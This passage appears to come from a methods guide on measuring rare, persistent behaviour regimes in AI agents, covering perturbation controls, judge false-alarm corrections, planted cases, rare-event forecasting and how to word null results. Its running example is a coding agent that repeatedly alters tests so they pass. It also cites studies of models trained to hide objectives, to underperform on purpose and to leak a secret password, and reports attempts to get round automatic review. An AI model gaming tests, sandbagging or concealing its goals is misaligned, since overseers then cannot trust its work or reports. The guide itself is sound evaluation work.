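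Such tests need controls because, in the study, two runs with the same opening and no added text still finished in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time. The next table gives the results for 200 runs at each amount of added text.

| Tokens added | Finished in a different cluster from the control | Excess over ordinary randomness | Switched at once and finished in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
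| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Ordinary randomness accounts for much of the redirection seen at about 40 tokens, and few of the runs made an immediate and lasting switch. Without the controls, an evaluator might report that about 40 tokens are enough to redirect half the runs. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs switched cluster at once. Of these, 32 finished in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended up somewhere else. The lasting share also depends on the grouping method, and was 10 per cent with four clusters and 39.5 per cent with the density-based method HDBSCAN.

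These runs kept only the last 12,000 characters of text. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history and found more lasting change. With 1,500 added tokens, 79 per cent of runs switched at once and finished outside their original cluster, and 51 per cent were still in the cluster they had switched to. The proposed explanation is that the added text drops out of the shorter history within 10 to 15 steps, and the run then drifts back.

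The figures for 400 tokens, the largest amount that both versions received, don't support this explanation well.

| Memory | Switched at once | Finished in the new cluster | Finished outside the original cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 34.5% | 16% | 28% |
| Full history | 68% | 29% | 53% |

Among the runs that switched at once, 46 per cent stayed in the new cluster with the short memory and 43 per cent with the full history. Nearly all the difference was therefore already present at the switch, when the old and new text together fitted within about 12,000 characters. Differences in how the two experiments drew their clusters might explain it. The paper also gives 36 per cent instead of 28 per cent for the last figure in the first row, which is impossible given its own counts, since only 34.5 per cent switched in the first place.

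The evidence is clearer for loops that replace the whole text at each step. In these loops, the added text normally becomes the entire next state, so a switch is almost automatic. Kaplanski therefore compared them with a version in which the model saw the added text for one step but the loop kept only the model's reply. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Loop | Tokens added | Switched when the loop kept the added text | Switched when the model saw it for one step |
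|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, keeping earlier text | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue the text, keeping earlier text | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replacing earlier text | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, replacing earlier text | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replacing earlier text | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replacing earlier text | 200 | 92% | 12% |

The replacing loops therefore seemed fragile mostly because the rule overwrote their text. In the loop that kept its earlier text, the 36 and 40 per cent for one-step exposure are barely above the 34.7 per cent measured in the main experiment without added text.

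The 30-step runs also have only 14 steps after the disturbance. Kaplanski continued the full-history runs with the largest additions for another 50 steps. With 1,500 tokens, the share in the new cluster hardly changed, but with 2,000 tokens it rose from 31 to 46 per cent. The share could not have risen if it counted only runs that had never left the new cluster, so some runs must have left and come back. To measure dwell times, an evaluator has to check every step from the disturbance to the end of the run.

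The same design would work for a coding agent that has started altering tests. From several saved states in the regime, the evaluator could run 40 continuations with a reminder to leave the tests alone, 40 with an irrelevant message of the same length, and 40 with no message. In the running example, about 9 of each 40 would leave the regime within 100 steps on their own. If 30 of the reminded agents stopped but 20 of those were altering tests again by step 100, the reminder would have interrupted the regime without ending it. The evaluator should also record whether the reminder stays in the agent's context, because a later summary could remove it.

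## From test results to claims about deployment

Estimates of entry rates and dwell times are only as reliable as the detections they are based on. When a regime is rare, judges' false positives can outnumber the real cases.

### False alarms at low rates

In the running case, about 2 of the 200 rollouts enter the regime. Suppose the judge flags 90 per cent of such rollouts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average it will flag about 1.8 rollouts that enter the regime and 2 that don't, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. An evaluator who counted flags would report a rate of 1.9 per cent, almost twice the true rate.

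The odds that an alarm is real are

[p/(1 − p)] × (r/f),

where p is the share of rollouts with the regime, r is the share of those that the judge flags (its *sensitivity*), and f is the share of ordinary rollouts that it wrongly flags. Here r/f is 90 and the odds are about 0.9 to 1. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would barely help, because half the alarms would still be false. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about 1 ordinary rollout in 1,000.

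*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false alarms matter more than missed cases when a behaviour is rare. Experts who reviewed the false alarms usually found that the content was borderline rather than harmless. Some of an evaluator's false alarms may also be borderline, such as when an agent edits a test for a doubtful reason.

Real judges can do much worse than the one in the example. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check citations. If 2 per cent of citations are bad, only about 1 in 25 of the citations GPT-5.1 flags is bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89 per cent of the bad citations, but they also flagged so many good ones that fewer than 3 per cent of the citations they flagged were bad.

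Sometimes every response a classifier flags is a false alarm. *AuditBench* describes fixing a fault that had made one model write the user's next message as well as its own. After the fix, a classifier flagged 0.6 per cent of 4,000 new responses, or about 24, and inspection showed that none of them had the fault.

### Correcting the count

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the count:

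p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

With the error rates above, 4 alarms in 200 rollouts give a corrected rate of 1.1 per cent. One alarm gives −0.6 per cent, which the evaluator would have to report as zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates r and f from human-labelled traces and gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both. In the running case, this interval would be too wide to be useful. With 200 labelled ordinary traces and 20 from the regime, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the standard error would be 1.1 points, because there are so few rollouts.

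The correction is more useful in large tests, where nobody can read every alarm but the evaluator can choose which traces people label. For a 1 per cent rate and the error rates above, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the smallest variance when people label about 33 ordinary traces for every trace from the regime, because uncertainty about false alarms matters most.

The formula fails if the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative regardless of the true rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case from a small study of their own company's food-ordering agent. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them.

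The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. In 114 of these, the note described trouble with order confirmations or the shopping cart. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge marked down 113 of the 114 conversations for "brand voice". The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores. An evaluator should therefore run a few known failures through the whole process and confirm that they appear in the final count.

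Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge was weakest on problems visible only across several turns. This is a concern for persistent regimes because a single step may look harmless.

### Checking each sighting

With only four alarms, the evaluator can have someone read every flagged trace in full. The reader should rely on the record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account of them, and check whether a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction explains the behaviour. They should also note where the behaviour starts and stops, to distinguish a regime from a single bad action.

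Automatic labels can be wrong even when the detector works as designed. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong answer. Models often continued with the right value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. A detector that looked for repeated calculations therefore recorded no check, although the model had recovered. These labels agreed poorly with human reviewers' judgements (kappa = 0.29). In a pilot test, all ten of one model's failures were runs that reached the step limit before giving an answer.

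A second judge can reduce the number of flagged traces that need reading. If its errors were as rare as the first judge's and independent of them, both would flag about 1.6 real cases and 0.02 false ones on average. But two similar models will probably misclassify the same traces. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 62 per cent of the traces flagged by both are real cases.

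Giving the second judge a different task may help. Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems. This process confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22. But a second judge who sees only flagged traces can't recover cases that the first one missed.

Rerunning the system from the same starting point shows whether the behaviour is easy to repeat, but not whether the original sighting was real. If the regime is rare purely by chance, 20 reruns usually won't reproduce it. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee a repeat either. Adeniji and colleagues found that, at that setting, one model's answers to 8 per cent of questions changed between correct and incorrect across identical reruns. An imperfect copy of the environment adds more variation, as OpenAI warned about its own replays.

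*AuditBench* may have dismissed some behaviours too quickly for this reason. It used a language model to search 11,060 transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted, and could reliably reproduce only the fault that made models write the user's messages. The others appeared in less than 1 per cent of about 17,000 new responses, and the paper suggests they were accidents of sampling rather than genuine side effects. But the regime in the running case also appears in just under 1 per cent of rollouts.

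Saved states give a better test of persistence. Suppose the evaluator restores the state a few steps after the behaviour began and runs 20 continuations of 50 steps. With a mean dwell time of 400 steps, about 18 should still be in the regime at the end. If the original behaviour was a one-off mistake, most should return to normal quickly. All 20 continuations come from the same entry into the regime, so the evaluator should still count only one sighting.

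### Measuring what the search misses

Reading the flagged traces doesn't show how many real cases the judge missed. Checking a sample of unflagged traces rarely helps, because missed cases are so rare. In this example, a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity misses only about 1 case per 1,000 rollouts, so a reader who checked 50 unflagged traces would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding a missed case.

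The evaluator can instead plant known cases, as when testing a slow coordinate, and count how many the judge and reader find. Let d be the share they find. Each ordinary test rollout then has a probability of dp, not p, of producing a confirmed sighting. With no sightings in n rollouts, the 95 per cent upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If the search detects 80 per cent of planted cases, the bound for 200 rollouts rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 per cent.

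The detection rate, d, is uncertain. If the evaluator finds 16 of 20 planted cases, the exact 95 per cent interval for d runs from 56 to 94 per cent. Using the lower end raises the bound to 2.6 per cent. Finding 40 of 50 would give a bound of 2.2 per cent, but the extra planted rollouts use more of the budget.

The planted cases also have to resemble real ones. Suppose the search finds 95 per cent of longer visits but only 20 per cent of those that leave 50 steps or fewer in the trace. These short visits make up about a fifth of entries in the running case, so the overall detection rate is 80 per cent. An evaluator who planted only long visits would measure 95 per cent and report a bound that is too low. If real cases are subtler than planted ones and the search finds only 40 per cent of them, the bound should be 3.7 per cent.

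Planted traces test only whether the search recognises the regime. Testing whether it can elicit the regime requires a model trained to have the behaviour, such as the 56 models in *AuditBench*. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each of these models, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

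| Tools available to the investigator | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and ready-made Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a tool that writes many openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model to have the hidden behaviour and not to confess it. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest models, no extra tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

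Human teams have done better in at least one case. *AuditBench* mentions an earlier experiment in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another experiment, access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

These percentages can't be used as d in the formula, because each one describes a whole investigation, while d is the chance of recognising the regime in one rollout. Many of the planted behaviours also appeared often. Flattery, for example, appeared in ordinary replies. A search that finds these behaviours half the time could do much worse on one that appears in 1 rollout in 100.

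In one of the planted behaviours, the model slowly became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour. Evidence of a slow change is therefore not enough to identify the behaviour if the person or model reading it has the wrong explanation in mind.

### Forecasting the worst query

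Even a correct bound on the average rate doesn't show how risky the worst starting points will be when many more people use the system. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast that risk from a much smaller test.

For each query, they estimate the probability p that a response shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate p from the model's token probabilities, even when that output never appears. Otherwise they sample many responses. They then convert each probability into a score,

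ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p but spreads out very small probabilities.

The next step is to take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest. The researchers fit a straight line,

ln(share of queries that reach ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert ψ back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, gives a reason to expect a line because, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a high score falls roughly linearly as the score rises.

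On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the test gives the 1-in-100 query a probability of 0.01 per cent and the 1-in-1,000 query a probability of 0.1 per cent, that factor is 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst one | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
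| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could compare forecasts from up to 1,000 queries with the actual worst case among as many as 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low.

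The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors probably concern events too unlikely to matter, since some of the probabilities were below 1 in 10^20.

Anthropic tested the method over at most about three orders of magnitude. The paper suggests it would extend to billions of queries, but gives no direct evidence.

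The method also needs a probability for each query, which one long rollout can't provide. At 100 rollouts per starting point, the budget in the running case would cover only two starting points, but the line needs ten scores. An evaluator with access to the model could use importance sampling to get by with fewer rollouts. Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with extreme value theory and report that the combination can model the risk from unseen queries. However, they tested on 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries and forecast the other 70 per cent, a group only 2.3 times as large.

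If every starting point has the same risk, as in the running case, no line is needed. With 1 million deployed rollouts of 500 steps, an upper bound of 1.9 per cent means up to about 19,000 of them could enter the regime.

### A rare mode outside the test set

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecast is often too high. The method assigns the highest score in a test a fixed rarity, such as 1 in 1,000, but the score's true rarity varies from sample to sample. On the method's logarithmic scale, the score is on average rarer than the assigned value. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply, and forecasts that extend it tend to be too high. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only about a third of its forecasts were too low.

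The forecast can be much too low, however, if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set missed. Suppose that 1 query in 5,000 is of a kind that produces the behaviour half the time, and that the other queries follow the line in the table. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, the forecast worst case among 100,000 queries would be 2.1 per cent, but about 20 of those queries would have a 50 per cent chance of producing the behaviour.

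Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were too low.

Forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible cause is that the sample used for the forecast was missing a kind of prompt. Another is that the scores rise faster than a straight line even within one kind.

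This exception matters for hidden regimes because a regime may be a separate pattern that only unusual situations trigger, not an extreme version of ordinary behaviour. Scores from ordinary tasks would then contain little information about it, and better curve-fitting can't fix that. The evaluator needs starting points that include the unusual situations.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose retraining the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main tests, retraining reduced the squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. But the method needs large training sets that include the rare cases, and they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Without a safeguard, retraining can also make failures easier to predict by making the model worse. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking the password rose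 from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

Both studies extrapolate to more queries, not to longer rollouts, so their forecasts don't cover a regime that appears only in rollouts longer than those tested. In its forecasts, Anthropic also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and it didn't test what happens when users start doing something new.

### Wording a null result

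A common mistake is to report a count of zero as a rate of zero. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts. If those rollouts were independent and the judge missed nothing, the upper bound on the misgrading rate would be about 0.11 per cent. They also mention the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a share of 0.0 per cent for attempts to get round an automatic review. A reader needs the number of samples to turn such a percentage into a bound.

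If neither of two models fails in testing, the results can't show which is safer. In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, 2,000 rollouts from each model typically contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether extra training had made failures rarer. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to show that it had.

A report should give enough detail for readers to recalculate the bound. It should state how many starting points there were, how the evaluator chose them and how many rollouts each one had. It should also give the length of the rollouts and the number that ended early, because 200 rollouts that stop after 100 of 500 planned steps contain only a fifth of the planned steps. If the evaluator altered the model or copied unfinished rollouts, the report should include the statistical weights and the number of independent original rollouts.

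The report should also describe the judge's errors and the planted cases used to estimate the detection rate. For each automatic label, Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing the evidence, whether the question applied to that trace, whether the run was cut off, and any human corrections. These details matter for a null result because a trace the judge couldn't assess shouldn't be counted as clean.

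Suppose the evaluator in the running case confirms no sightings. The result could read:

> We ran the unmodified agent once on each of 200 coding tasks drawn at random from last month's use, having fixed the number of rollouts in advance. Each rollout lasted 500 steps. We looked for agents repeatedly altering tests to make them pass. Our judge flagged two traces, but two people read both in full and concluded that the edits were legitimate repairs, so we confirmed no cases. The same procedure found 40 of 50 cases that we had planted in other rollouts, including some cases shorter than 50 steps. If real cases are equally easy to detect, the 95 per cent upper bound on the regime's frequency is 1.9 per cent of rollouts. Using the lower end of the interval for our detection rate raises this to 2.2 per cent. At 1.9 per cent, about 19,000 of every million similar rollouts would enter the regime.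 These figures assume that rollouts are independent and that future tasks resemble last month's. They don't cover behaviour that starts after step 500, other kinds of task, or regimes that our judge was not set up to detect.
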